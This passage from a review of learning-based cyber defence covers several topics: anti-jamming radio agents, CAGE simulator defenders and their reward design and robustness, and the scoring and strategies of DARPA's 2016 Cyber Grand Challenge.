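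Zhang and colleagues compared their method in simulation with the opponent-modelling method, a preset hopping sequence, standard deep Q-learning and an equilibrium strategy. A sweeping jammer and a learning jammer attacked together, and the learning jammer kept updating during the test. The sender using the new method matched the throughput of the opponent-modelling method without seeing the jammer's actions, and needed up to 70 per cent fewer training episodes.

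In the main comparison, however, the sender updated its policy ten times for every update by the jammer. About 70 per cent of transmissions got through when both updated equally often, and about 95 per cent when the jammer's policy was frozen. A sender choosing at random would avoid the learning jammer in roughly 70 per cent of hops, though the sweeping jammer would spoil some of those. Zhang and colleagues report that their method still beat the equilibrium strategy when update rates were equal. They did not publish a test in which the jammer updated faster than the sender, which is the case a defender should worry about most.

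### A jammer unlike the one in training

A defence that does very well against one jammer can fail against another. *A hidden anti-jamming method based on deep reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested four defences on ten simulated channels against two jammers. One was a follower, which moves to the channel the sender has just used, and the other used Q-learning. The table gives the probability that the jammer hit the sender.

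| Defence | Follower jammer | Q-learning jammer |
|---|---|---|
| Preset hopping sequence | 8.7% | 76.8% |
| Adaptive hopping | 45.8% | 25.6% |
| Deep Q-learning that avoids jamming | 1.1% | 23.4% |
| Deep Q-learning that also avoids being followed | 0.9% | 8.7% |

Preset hopping easily beats adaptive hopping against the follower jammer, but does far worse than adaptive hopping against the learning jammer. An organisation that tested only against followers would choose preset hopping, which is the wrong choice against a learner. The Q-learning jammer seems to have learned during the runs, because preset hopping's throughput fell as they went on.

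The last defence in the table earns extra reward when the jammer's moves do not track its own. It held up best, but it permanently stops training once its prediction error is low enough. The published procedure has no step that would restart training if the jammer changed afterwards.

Sagduyu and colleagues, whose work had US Army funding, tested recovery more directly. Their learning sender controlled its transmission power, and the simulated jammer moved closer or further away every 5,000 episodes. Each time the jammer moved closer, jamming spiked and throughput dropped, and the sender recovered within what they call a small number of episodes by lowering its power. Over the whole run with a noise-free jammer, the learning sender collected a total reward of about 36,600, compared with about 430 for a sender that always transmitted at full power.

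This setup favours quick recovery. The sender's policy depends entirely on a table of 202 numbers, and the jammer alternates between the same two positions under a fixed rule. Each episode contains 200 slots, so the sender makes 1,000 decisions in just five episodes. Sagduyu and colleagues warn that policies trained against jammers that ignore the sender will fail when a sophisticated jammer adapts.

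A defender may never finish recovering against a jammer that learns. *On the Performance of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Anti-Jamming Method Confronting Intelligent Jammer* derives a condition under which a deep reinforcement learning defender cannot converge, and its simulations confirm the result. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue, though informally, that a defender may lose much of its effectiveness if the jammer changes strategy before the defender has converged.

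Before recovering, a defender also has to work out why accuracy fell, because a jammer and an ordinary change in radio conditions call for different responses. Wang, Zhong and colleagues found that they could distinguish the two using their pair of dissimilar policies. Accuracy fluctuated around 55 per cent under attack but dropped almost to zero after a change in the channels. In their demonstration, the sender took 8,000 slots to confirm an attack and switch to the imitation defence. If slots lasted ten milliseconds, like the hops in Zhang and colleagues' study, that would take 80 seconds, compared with about 83 minutes to repeat the original 500,000 slots of training.

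### Radio hardware and human supervision

All the numbers so far come from simulation. *A Game-Theoretic Learning Framework for Multi-Agent Intelligent Wireless Networks* (2018) describes a test on real radios in which two learning users sent pictures over five channels and avoided both the jammer and each other, but the jammer swept through the channels in a fixed order. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 study that implemented an intelligent jammer in a verification system, so hardware for learning jammers also exists. None of the experiments described here tests a learning sender against a learning jammer on real radios.

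*Learning to Coordinate in a Decentralized Cognitive Radio Network in Presence of Jammers* (2018) reports another over-the-air experiment, with eight channels. Each slot lasted a tenth of a second so that people could follow the channels by eye. This slower pace limited each run to 7,000 slots, or about 12 minutes. Watching a channel display is only a small part of oversight, but it let people see what the radios were doing. At ten milliseconds per hop, a radio would make 6,000 decisions while a person spent one minute checking an alert.

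None of the simulation studies by Sagduyu, Zhang, the two Wang groups and their colleagues includes a human supervisor or any measure of oversight. They report throughput, accuracy and training time, but did not test whether an operator could understand the agent's choices, notice that it had started to fail, or stop it in time. The jammer that Wang, Zhong and colleagues simulated repeated its cycle about every 2,000 slots, which would take about 20 seconds at 10 milliseconds per slot. It might have retrained and started the next round of the attack before an operator had diagnosed the last one.

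A limit set in advance looks more practical. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Model-Adaptive and Risk-Constrained Frequency Hopping Against Predictive Jammers*, give their sender an explicit cap on risk. Let $p(k)$ be the probability that the sender uses channel $k$, and $h(k)$ the probability that the jammer attacks it. In every slot the sender must satisfy

$$\sum_k p(k)\,h(k)\le\tau.$$

The left side is the chance of being hit, and $\tau$ is the cap. If the learned policy exceeds the cap, the software switches to the nearest policy that stays within it. If even the safest channel exceeds the cap, the software uses it anyway and records the violation.

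Chen and Zhou simulated 12 channels with one under attack in each slot. Against their toughest opponent, a jammer with inside knowledge, a standard learner was jammed in 17.2 per cent of slots. Capping this rate at 11 per cent brought it down to 10.8 per cent, with throughput about 4 per cent lower than with their uncapped method. Tightening the cap from 14 to 8.5 per cent cut throughput by about a sixth. Against a jammer that attacked at random, the 11 per cent cap did not reduce throughput.

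The cap resembles the anticipatory oversight that Baum and Laux describe, since a person could choose $\tau$ and the sender could keep learning within that limit. But Chen and Zhou do not present it as human oversight, and they chose $\tau$ with a calibration run. The guarantee also requires the sender to know the attack probabilities, which the simulation supplies. If the estimates are off by up to five percentage points, a cap of 11 per cent guarantees a limit of only 16 per cent. The jammer must also commit to its target before the sender forms its policy. The jammer can use the whole history of play in its forecast, but the model gives it no reward of its own to learn from. The method has not yet been tested on real radios.

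### From channels to servers

The ranking of defences very probably depends on the opponent in computer networks too, since nothing about this dependence is specific to radio. Network defenders should expect rankings to reverse when the attacker changes, as they did for the two hopping methods. Relative speed should also matter in networks. A defender that adapts well to a slow opponent may lose most of its advantage when the opponent speeds up.

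Recovery times do not transfer so easily, because a network defender makes decisions far less often. At the five-second pace of Du and Kiekintveld's agent, the 8,000 decisions that Wang, Zhong and colleagues' sender needed to confirm an attack would take 11 hours, and 500,000 would take 29 days. The defender might need fewer decisions if each alert carried more information, but alerts are usually harder to interpret than a failed transmission.

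The biggest difference is how much harm a mistake does. A sender that picks a bad channel loses a hundredth of a second of data and can try again. A long run of failures matters, especially if the link controls a vehicle or carries an emergency call, but single errors do so little harm that a sender can learn from thousands of them. A defender that wrongly isolates a hospital's records server may delay treatment, and reconnecting the server does not undo the delay.

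The sender in Wang, Zhong and colleagues' experiment explored by choosing at random in one slot out of ten, which lowered its accuracy by about ten percentage points. A network agent that explored at the same rate and acted every five seconds would take more than 1,700 random actions a day, some of which would isolate or reboot healthy machines. At the 1 per cent rate that Sagduyu and colleagues settle on, it would still take about 170.

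Radio researchers partly address the problem of disruptive responses through the rewards they set. Xiao and colleagues penalise their mobile device for changing channel, and much more for moving to a new location, so it learns to move only when jamming is heavy. Du and Kiekintveld's penalty for interrupting users serves the same purpose. But a penalty only discourages an action, and the agent still has to try actions during training to learn their penalties. An agent meant for a working hospital network would have to do that training elsewhere.

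## Simulated computer networks defended by trained agents

Researchers train most network defence agents on artificial networks, where isolating the wrong server lowers the agent's score instead of, say, delaying a patient's treatment. *Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes simulated networks, which are programs that move between defined states, from emulated networks, which are made of virtual machines. Emulation is more realistic but slower. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) cites an emulated network in which one practice attack took 20 to 30 minutes. At 20 minutes each, a million attacks run one after another would take 38 years.

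CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym, is the simulator used in the CAGE Challenges, a series of public competitions. Teams enter blue agents, and the organisers supply the red agents. In each of the first two challenges, a single agent defended a small enterprise network. The third used a network of drones, and the fourth has several blue agents that share one score but can exchange little information. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, call the series the most used simulator for comparing defenders, so its design choices affect much of the evidence.

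### Thirteen machines and two scripted attackers

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes CAGE Challenge 2 in detail. Its network supports a factory and has 13 machines, or hosts, in three subnets separated by firewalls. The first subnet holds five hosts that belong to ordinary users. The second holds three enterprise servers and the defender's machine, and the third holds three operational hosts and the operational server, which keeps the factory running.

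The attacker starts with root access (full control) on one user host and tries to disrupt the operational server. The organisers wrote two attack scripts. B-line has the network's layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander has to explore, and tries to gain root access on every host in one subnet before moving to the next. A third script, Sleep, does nothing, which tests whether a defender reacts to threats that don't exist.

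At each step the defender sees 52 bits of information, four for each host, and picks one of 145 actions. It can:

- monitor the whole network or analyse one host closely;
- plant a decoy service that wastes the attacker's time;
- use Remove, which evicts an attacker who does not yet have root access;
- use Restore, which resets a host to a clean state and evicts any attacker;
- do nothing.

The reward for each step is

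$$R=-0.1(h-1)-s-c-10d,$$

where $h$ is the number of ordinary hosts on which the attacker has root access and $s$ the number of servers. The term $c$ is 1 if the defender used Restore, and $d$ is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. The formula subtracts one from $h$ because the defender cannot clear the host where the attack begins. A perfect score is therefore zero.

A short episode under these rules might go as follows.

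| Step | Attacker | Defender | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the other user hosts | Monitors the network | 0 |
| 2 | Scans one of them | Plants a decoy on a server | 0 |
| 3 | Breaks into that host with limited access | Monitors the network | 0 |
| 4 | Gains root access on the host | Analyses the host | −0.1 |
| 5 | Looks for a server in the next subnet | Restores the host | −1 |

The total is −1.1. If the defender had used Remove before the attacker gained root access, it would have lost no points in the episode. Restoring the host carries the same penalty as leaving the attacker there for ten steps, so near the end of an episode an agent can score better by tolerating an intruder on a user host, provided the intruder goes no further. The penalties are far larger if the attacker reaches the servers. If it holds that host, one enterprise server and the operational server, and disrupts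 the operational server, the defender loses 12.1 points at every step.

According to the organisers' baseline results, a defender that does nothing loses an average of 1,134 points over 100 steps against B-line, while their own trained agent loses 30.

### The winning designs

Teams submitted 18 agents to CAGE Challenge 2. The organisers tested each one against each attacker in episodes of 30, 50 and 100 steps, normally running 1,000 episodes of each combination. Kiely and colleagues sorted the entries into four classes. Some used a single trained policy. Hierarchical agents used a selector to choose between several policies, typically by identifying the attacker. In ensembles, several policies voted on each action. The one entry without a neural network searched through possible moves, but it was too slow to complete the tests and scored lowest.

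Hierarchical agents did best in most trials, followed by ensembles and then single policies, but results varied widely within each class. Over 100 steps against Meander, the best hierarchical agent lost about 17 points and the worst about 58. The worst, from Wolk and colleagues, used one policy to choose an action and another to choose the target, and had no policies dedicated to particular attackers. Hierarchical agents probably get most of their advantage from matching a specialist to the attacker, which helps only if the designers anticipated that attacker.

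The three leading entries scored about equally well with very different strategies. One mainly analysed hosts and removed the attacker early, while the other two relied on decoys. The defender can plant a decoy in one step, and the attacker usually loses at least two steps to it.

The same agent could also behave differently against different attackers. Wolk and colleagues' ensemble, the second-placed entry, mostly planted one type of decoy against B-line. Against Meander, it used a broader range of decoys and restored more hosts. It used the same policy in both cases and was not given the attacker's identity. A reviewer who had watched it only against B-line might have mistaken the extra restores against Meander for a fault.

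### Changed attackers and changed networks

A defender that does well against one script can do badly against the other. Foley and Highnam (2022), in *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning*, describe the winner of the first CAGE Challenge, which used a similar network and the same attackers. They trained one policy against each attacker and tested both policies against both attackers. The policy trained against B-line lost 11 points per episode against B-line but 61 against Meander. The policy trained against Meander lost 7 points against Meander and 39 against B-line. A controller that chose between the two policies at each step solved the problem for these two attackers, losing 11 points against B-line and 6 against Meander.

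Wolk and colleagues tested a new version of the Meander attacker that can attack hosts it already controls. Such attacks waste turns, and simple baseline defenders, including one that acted at random, did better against the new version than against the original. Yet five of the six trained defenders did worse, losing between 11 and 65 per cent more points. The new version sometimes returned to hosts it had lost, which these defenders had never encountered in training, so it could cause more trouble without being more skilled. The extra losses were small in absolute terms, at about seven points for most of the affected defenders, and the trained defenders still far outperformed the baselines.

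Changing the network hurt the defenders' performance more. Wolk and colleagues made three altered versions of the network. One swapped the identities of four user hosts, another swapped two enterprise servers, and the third gave the attacker extra routes between subnets. The table shows four of their defenders' total scores over all attackers and episode lengths.

| Defender | Original network | User hosts swapped | Servers swapped | Routes added |
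|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ensembles | −57 | −166 | −172 | −71 |
| Single policy trained in stages | −70 | −132 | −132 | −88 |
| Single tuned policy | −73 | −95 | −166 | −74 |
| Action policy plus target policy | −120 | −177 | −256 | −117 |

The best defender on the original network lost about three times as many points after either swap, and scored worse than both single policies when the user hosts changed. Each bit of the agents' input refers to one host, so the agents had learned facts about individual machines. Decoys work only on certain operating systems, and a decoy that worked on one server was useless on its replacement. Wolk and colleagues consider the swaps unlikely in practice, because defenders usually know what their machines are. Unknown attack routes are more realistic, and most agents coped with them fairly well.

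Results from CAGE Challenge 4 are more worrying. Rice and colleagues tested its two reference defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, against a scripted attacker they had adjusted by hand to focus on disruption. KEEP's average loss rose from 187 to 1,116 points, and H-MARL Expert's from 136 to 843. Some of this increase reflects the attacker more than the defenders, since each compromise did more harm. *Trident* (2026), which used attackers that adapt to the defence, reports an average performance loss of 628 per cent across four leading CAGE 4 defenders. These increases are in penalty points, not in a real intruder's chance of success. But they suggest that scores against the standard attacker greatly overstate how well a defender would perform against one that looks for its weaknesses.

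### Training both sides

An obvious remedy is to train defenders against attackers that also learn, as McDonald (2023) did in CybORG in *Competitive Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations*. McDonald warns that if both sides simply learn at the same time, they often repeat the same progression of counter-strategies, as the sender and jammer did in the two-channel game. To avoid this, McDonald used a form of fictitious play. In each generation, new, randomised policies for red and blue are trained against a sample of earlier opponents until they stop improving. McDonald then estimated how exploitable the resulting policies were by training dedicated opponents to beat them.

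In *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025) used double oracle, which takes a lot of computation here because each counter-strategy added to a side's list requires another round of reinforcement learning. They sped up training with extra rewards in a form that does not change which policy is best. They also let several learning algorithms supply counter-strategies, so that the evaluation depends less on the weaknesses of any one algorithm. Weighted mixtures of policies produced this way have reduced defenders' exploitability in simulation.

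Double oracle's guarantee depends on finding true best responses, which *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) calls intractable in a large network. One difficulty, as *CyGym* (2025) explains, is that a player may act on any combination of devices at once, so even 13 devices give 8,192 combinations for each type of action. Both works therefore use learned approximations of best responses, and any exploitability measured this way is again only a lower bound on the true value.

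Scores during joint training can also be misleading, because a defender's score may fall only because its opponent has improved. *Trident* avoids part of this problem by attacking defenders that have finished training. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) extends CAGE 4 so that both teams can evolve, and uses a version in which only one team evolves as its baseline.

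Training attackers and defenders together does not always converge either. Wolk and colleagues note that Hammar and Stadler, who trained agents against copies of themselves and a pool of past opponents, struggled to find an optimal policy against a changing attacker. Hammar and Stadler later reduced the defender's problem to choosing when to intervene and obtained a more robust solution. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, describe the resulting agent as having just two actions, "stop" and "continue". An agent with so few choices is also easier for a supervisor to follow, though somebody still has to decide what the intervention should be.

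Joint training moves much of the retraining to before deployment but does not remove the need for it. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) proposes additions to the usual design that are meant to avoid the retraining agents often need when a network's layout or size changes. A fixed simulation cannot show how often an organisation would have to retrain its agents, because that depends on how often its network and its attackers change.

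Retraining is also unreliable. Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP three times using a repaired version of its published procedure, changing only the random starting conditions. One run matched the published agent's score of about −191. The other two fell short by 27 and 125 points. An organisation that retrained its defender every month would have to test each new agent, because it could be worse than the last even if the procedure, the network and the attacker stayed the same.

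### How rewards produce unwanted defence

The standard CAGE reward penalises a restore as much as one step with an attacker controlling a server, and ten times as much as one step with an attacker controlling a user host. Engineers use detailed rewards like this, known as dense rewards, because frequent feedback speeds up learning. But the sizes of the penalties are guesses, and an agent will exploit any that are wrong.

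Small changes in these numbers can alter how an agent defends a network. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) used a language model to propose rewards for a defender in Cyberwheel, another simulator. According to the study, the defender may plant fewer decoys and more often do nothing if the penalty for an attacker's actions is low, and may plant more decoys if the penalty is high.

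In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) compared dense rewards with sparse ones, which give points only in a few situations. They used Yawning Titan, a simple simulator, with networks of 2 to 50 machines, and MiniCAGE, a corrected and faster version of CAGE 2. They did 25 separate training runs for each configuration.

Each group of agents had trained on a different reward, so Bates and colleagues compared them by the number of compromised machines instead. They included machines that the attacker took and lost within a single step. If the attacker holds two machines, takes a third and immediately loses it, their count is three, rather than the two that ordinary scoring would give. The table shows the average number of compromised machines per step.

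| Reward | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Points only for a secure network | 2.69 | 1.29 |
| Points for a secure network, penalty for the worst outcome | 2.00 | 1.35 |
| Penalty only for the worst outcome | 10.29 | 2.77 |
| Standard dense reward | 6.21 | 1.41 |

Rewarding the defender for a secure network worked best in both simulators, though the advantage in MiniCAGE was small. Penalising only the worst outcome worked badly. A defender trained this way gets less feedback as it improves, because the worst outcome becomes rarer.

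The MiniCAGE agents trained to keep the network secure also used Restore less often than those with the standard reward, even though they weren't penalised for restoring. Attackers gained root access on enterprise servers 1.3 times per episode against these agents, compared with 21.8 times against those with the standard reward. Bates and colleagues conclude that simpler rewards give safer policies that better match defenders' goals.

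That conclusion is less clear for MiniCAGE than for Yawning Titan. The agents trained to keep the network secure let attackers disrupt the operational server 0.28 times per episode, about nine times as often as agents with the standard reward. In their worst 5 per cent of performances, they had 3.11 compromised machines per step, compared with 2.02 for the standard agents. A factory owner who cared mainly about avoiding a shutdown might reasonably prefer the standard reward. The choice of reward therefore needs approval from someone who knows what the owner most wants to protect.

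*Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) also treats the choice of what to protect as a separate problem. Its training attacker switches at random between CAGE's usual targets and a database, a front-end server and an authentication server. A defender trained only against the usual attack scripts would get little practice protecting those three servers.

The order of moves also affects how well agents defend a network. In Yawning Titan, agents rewarded for a secure network and penalised for the worst outcome kept the average number of compromised machines at 0.9 when the attacker always moved first. The average rose to 4.5 when the order varied, which sometimes let the attacker move twice in a row. For agents with the standard reward, it rose from 5.65 to 13.24. Real attackers do not take turns, so results with a fixed order are probably too optimistic.

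### Recognising unfamiliar conditions and explaining decisions

Ideally, a deployed agent would notice when conditions no longer resembled its training, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection, and hand over to a person. The CAGE tests measure an easier skill, recognising conditions the agent has already met. Almost all the entries in CAGE 2 scored a perfect zero against the Sleep script, so they could tell that no attack was under way. Foley and Highnam's controller, which had to identify one of two known attackers, lost 8.43 points on average. A version that was always told which attacker it faced lost 8.41, and one that guessed lost 37.6.

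That controller has no "neither" option, so if it faced a new attacker, it would still pick one of its two specialists, and that specialist would still produce an action. Decision times would not reveal the problem either, because a neural network takes about as long to process an unfamiliar input as a familiar one. Wolk and colleagues found that their agents' decision times against the unfamiliar attacker were much the same as before, even though their scores fell.

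Recognizing an attacker is harder when it changes its policy partway through. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026) tries to infer the attacker's policy from what the defender observes. It describes a CAGE 2 attacker that starts as Meander and switches to B-line after a random number of steps. A defender that identified its opponent only at the start would use the wrong response after the switch. A good test of an alarm for such changes would measure how many steps it takes to respond and how often it raises false alarms, since frequent false alarms would add to the load of analysts who already ignore most of their alerts. An attacker might also manipulate the information a defender receives, and Hicks and colleagues say one earlier simulator included this possibility.

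Attempts to explain trained policies have mostly described what the agents do. Kiely and colleagues charted the share of each agent's actions that went to decoys, analysis, removal and so on. The charts showed which defenders relied on decoys and which on early removal. But as Kiely and colleagues acknowledge, two agents with nearly identical charts may still behave differently, because the charts do not show what the agents saw when they acted. Wolk and colleagues compared their own agents in the same way but gained no particular insight.

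Rice and colleagues went further by recording the true state of the network with each action and checking whether KEEP had restored the right machines. By KEEP's own criterion, 45.6 per cent of its restores were correct, compared with 65.2 per cent for a simple hand-written rule. The share counted as correct depends on the criterion, because a restore can be reasonable on the evidence available and still hit a clean machine. An auditor would want to know both how many restores were justified by the evidence, to assess the agent's judgement, and how many hit clean machines, to assess unnecessary disruption.

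None of these measures shows why an agent chose a particular action. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) placed agents built on language models in CAGE 4 teams alongside agents trained by reinforcement learning. Language-model agents can at least state reasons, and the paper proposed ways to analyse their reasoning about each action.

### From simulation to working networks

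In November 2025, 25 specialists from universities, companies and government met online to discuss the flaws in these simulators. Hicks and colleagues' report of the meeting divides the gap between simulation and reality into two parts. The first is the difference between the artificial network and a real one, including its users and attackers. The second comes from turning network defence into a learning problem with a fixed list of actions, a series of steps and a single numerical reward. Better virtual machines would narrow only the first part of the gap.

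The specialists complained repeatedly about "magic" observations, which give the agent information that no monitoring tool could reliably supply, such as confirmation that an attacker controls a host. An agent that relies on such information would perform poorly without it. Simulators can also provide too little information, since a few bits per host are much less than an analyst would normally have.

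Simulators also oversimplify time. In most of them every action takes one step, whereas on a real network a scan or a restore may take seconds or many minutes and overlap with other events. Simulations also reset after a fixed number of steps, such as 100 in CAGE 2. Hicks and colleagues point out that some real intruders stay in a network for months or years before they attack. A defender trained on short episodes has no incentive to prepare for that. If a simulator models everyday users badly, an agent may learn to stop attacks in ways that also disrupt normal work.

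Agents trained in a simulator can be moved to more realistic systems. Hicks and colleagues cite a British defence research programme that moved them to a system of virtual machines and physical hardware, with some success but a great deal of engineering. Wolk and colleagues' agents took between 0.3 and 28 milliseconds to choose an action, so computing speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle for networks of this size. Rice and colleagues know of no production network where a policy learned by reinforcement learning chooses the response to attacks.

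Even in a simulator, an agent's score can be a poor guide to its behaviour. Actions in CAGE 4 have different durations, and the simulator silently discards any order an agent receives while it is still busy. If the discarded order was a restore, the simulator still deducts a point. KEEP and H-MARL Expert both check whether they are busy before acting. When Rice and colleagues switched off this check in H-MARL Expert, its score fell by 146 points although it carried out the same actions.

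Chance also affects the rankings. Two identical copies of KEEP, tested on the same 100 scenarios, could get scores up to 15 points apart because the policy chooses actions partly at random. The gap between first and second place on the CAGE 4 leaderboard was less than five points. An organisation choosing between defenders based on so small a gap could easily pick the worse one.

Most of these studies include no human supervisor. Rice and colleagues built their recording system to measure what a human supervisor adds to a trained defender, but so far they have used a scripted rule that overrides the agents. When the rule sent its orders immediately, the simulator discarded those that reached a busy agent. Holding each order until the agent was free improved the two defenders' scores by 25 and 28 points against the standard attacker, and by 173 and 316 points against the more disruptive one.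 A human supervisor would face the same problem and, because the simulator gives no error message, could order a machine restored and wrongly believe that the agent had done it.

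## Machine-against-machine hacking competitions

In the simulators, a defender picks from a fixed list of actions, and a restore always evicts the attacker. Hacking competitions are more demanding because the machines must find flaws in unfamiliar programs, write working attacks and repairs, and keep the programs running while rivals attack them. Researchers call software that does all this without human help a cyber reasoning system.

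DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the first hacking contest between machines in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, as the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge. The contest adapted capture the flag, a game for human hackers in which all teams run copies of the same flawed programs and score by stealing secret data ("flags") from rivals' copies while protecting their own. DARPA later published the data from every round, so outsiders can check what each system did.

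### Seven systems behind an air gap

The competition began in 2014 with 104 teams, according to the University of Virginia's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, and seven reached the final. DARPA gave each finalist 64 powerful servers. The programs to be attacked and defended, called services here, ran on an operating system built for the contest. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018), a paper by the third-placed team, explains that this system offered programs seven basic functions, compared with more than 300 in Linux, which made automatic analysis much easier.

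According to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Event Information for Finalists* (2016), DARPA disconnected the teams from their machines the day before the final and certified an air gap, a physical separation that no cable or wireless signal crosses. Only the referees and DARPA's programme manager could cross it, and data left through a one-way link. The systems received no notice that the real final had begun. Only the programme manager could decide whether to stop play after a hardware failure. Teams could leave a sealed disc from which referees would try to reinstall a system after a catastrophe, but the teams could not help with the reinstallation.

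The final lasted 9 hours, 12 minutes and 32 seconds, according to the exact times in the archive in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), issued that night, gives almost ten hours, and the agency's statement the next day gives more than eight. The archive also records 96 rounds, which lasted about 5 minutes 45 seconds on average. Some reports give 95 rounds, probably because the data files number them from 0 to 95, as fuzyll (2016) points out in *the only winning move*.

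The organisers introduced 82 services over the day, usually with 15 in play at once. A system could submit a patched version of a service, a filter for its network traffic, or an attack on a particular rival's copy. The organisers ran every attack and installed every patch, so no system touched a rival's machine directly. Installing a patch took the service down for one round, during which rivals could download the patched program and look for remaining flaws.

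### The price of a patch

For each service in each round, a system earned

$$\text{score}=100\times A\times S\times E.$$

- $A$ is availability, from 0 to 1. The organisers tested whether the service still worked and measured how much time, memory and file space it used, and the worse result counted.
- $S$ is security, which was 2 if every attack on the service failed that round and 1 if any rival's attack succeeded.
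- $E$ is evaluation, equal to $1+k/6$, where $k$ is the number of the six rivals whose copies the system broke into.

*House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), written by the designers of the scoring, explains that they multiplied the three terms so that no team could win by excelling at only one. Running time or memory use could rise by up to 5 per cent without lowering the availability score, which fell steeply beyond that.

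Suppose a service has ten rounds left and its owner launches no attacks, so $E=1$. A rival breaks into it every round. Two patches would stop the attack. One doesn't slow the service, and the other slows it so much that $A$ drops to 0.4.

| Situation | First round | Each later round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked every round, no patch | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Attacked every round, fast patch | 0 | 200 | 1,800 |
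| Attacked every round, slow patch | 0 | 80 | 720 |
| Never attacked, no patch | 200 | 200 | 2,000 |

The slow patch stops every attack but still scores 280 points less than leaving the hole open. To break even over ten rounds, it would need an availability of about 0.56. Even the fast patch loses 200 points of uptime if nobody attacks. With ten rounds left, installing the fast patch in advance is worthwhile only if the chance of a sustained attack is above 20 per cent. A sensible defender therefore had to predict what its rivals would do.

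### Why the most secure system came second

*Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), the third-placed team's own account, lists the final scores. The University of Virginia, which helped build Xandra, ranks the systems on each part of the game.

| System | Points | Defence | Offence | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 6th | 6th | 1st |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 1st | 4th | 2nd |
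| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 2nd | 1st | 5th |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 3rd | 3rd | 4th |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 4th | 2nd | 6th |
| Jima | 246,437 | 7th | 7th | 3rd |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 5th | 5th | 7th |

Mayhem won largely by leaving flawed programs unpatched. Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, describes how the system, built by his company ForAllSecure, tested several candidate patches for each service and measured their overhead. If a patch added 5 per cent or more overhead, Mayhem might keep the original program unless it detected signs of an attack. It patched only ten services in the final. By Team Shellphish's count, rivals took 160 flags from Mayhem, compared with 61 from Xandra.

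Mayhem was also offline for most of the second half, and captured its last flags in round 49. According to fuzyll, this was because it was taking too long to receive data. The failure partly explains its low rank for offence, since it had broken into more services than any rival before then.

Mayhem lost surprisingly few points because of the failure. Its round-by-round scores, as reported by fuzyll, add up to 125,028 points over the last 46 rounds. A system that did nothing would have earned 125,300, and Xandra, which was still patching and attacking, earned 126,566. Mayhem led Xandra by about 9,500 points when the trouble started and finished 8,000 ahead. According to fuzyll's calculations, a machine that did nothing for the whole final would have scored 258,500 and come third.

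The outage was also easy to misread. TechBeacon, a trade publication, suggested that Mayhem might have been inactive because it had assessed patching as too risky. From outside, a crashed defender looks the same as one that has decided to wait. An operator watching only the score would have had little reason to check, because the score barely changed.

Xandra came second overall, although it allowed the fewest successful attacks. In *Xandra*, Nguyen-Tuong, Davidson and Hiser (2018) rank it first in security, second in availability and fourth in proving flaws in rivals' services. The owner of a network where a single theft would be a disaster might well have preferred Xandra to the winner.

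Rubeus did the most damage to its own score. It scored more than 3,000 points a round early on, but fell to a low of 744 in round 27. TechBeacon attributes its fourth-place finish to a patch that harmed the performance of the system it was meant to protect. In rounds 26 to 29, Rubeus earned about 6,300 points less than a machine doing nothing would have. It missed third place, and a $750,000 prize, by 2,693 points.

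Mechanical Phish had a similar collapse. In round 39 it patched one service, and the measured performance of all its other patched services dropped sharply. Team Shellphish attributes this to cross-talk in the scoring, where the load from one service disturbed the measurements of others. Mechanical Phish was designed to restore the original program when a patched service performed poorly, so it reverted every patched service at once and lost both uptime and protection.

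### Strategies written beforehand

Brumley says that the contest let attackers and defenders learn from each other. The systems did react to events, using feedback on their own patches and, in some cases, changing a service only after signs of an attack. But the published accounts describe systems following decision rules their builders had written, with no sign that any system revised its rules during play.

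Mechanical Phish shows how much could depend on such a rule. Its builders considered patching only the services for which they had already found an attack, expecting that rivals would soon find one too. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues write that, a few hours before the start, they decided to patch every service instead. Based on the qualifying round, they had assumed that rivals would break into about 70 per cent of the services, but the actual figure was 20 of 82, or 24 per cent.

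Team Shellphish later recalculated its score under other rules:

| Rule | Points | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch everything (the rule used) | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Never patch | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Patch a service after attacking it | 271,506 | 1st |

The team lost about 17,000 points to downtime after patching. On fuzyll's data, a system that did nothing would have lost about 25,900 points to attacks, whereas taking each of the 82 services down once would have lost it only 16,400, so flawless patches for everything would have beaten doing nothing. But Mechanical Phish, which patched 78 services, also had to withdraw ten patches because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it too much. Earlier tests had led the team to expect such trouble in fewer than 2 per cent of cases, so it had dropped its own performance checks.

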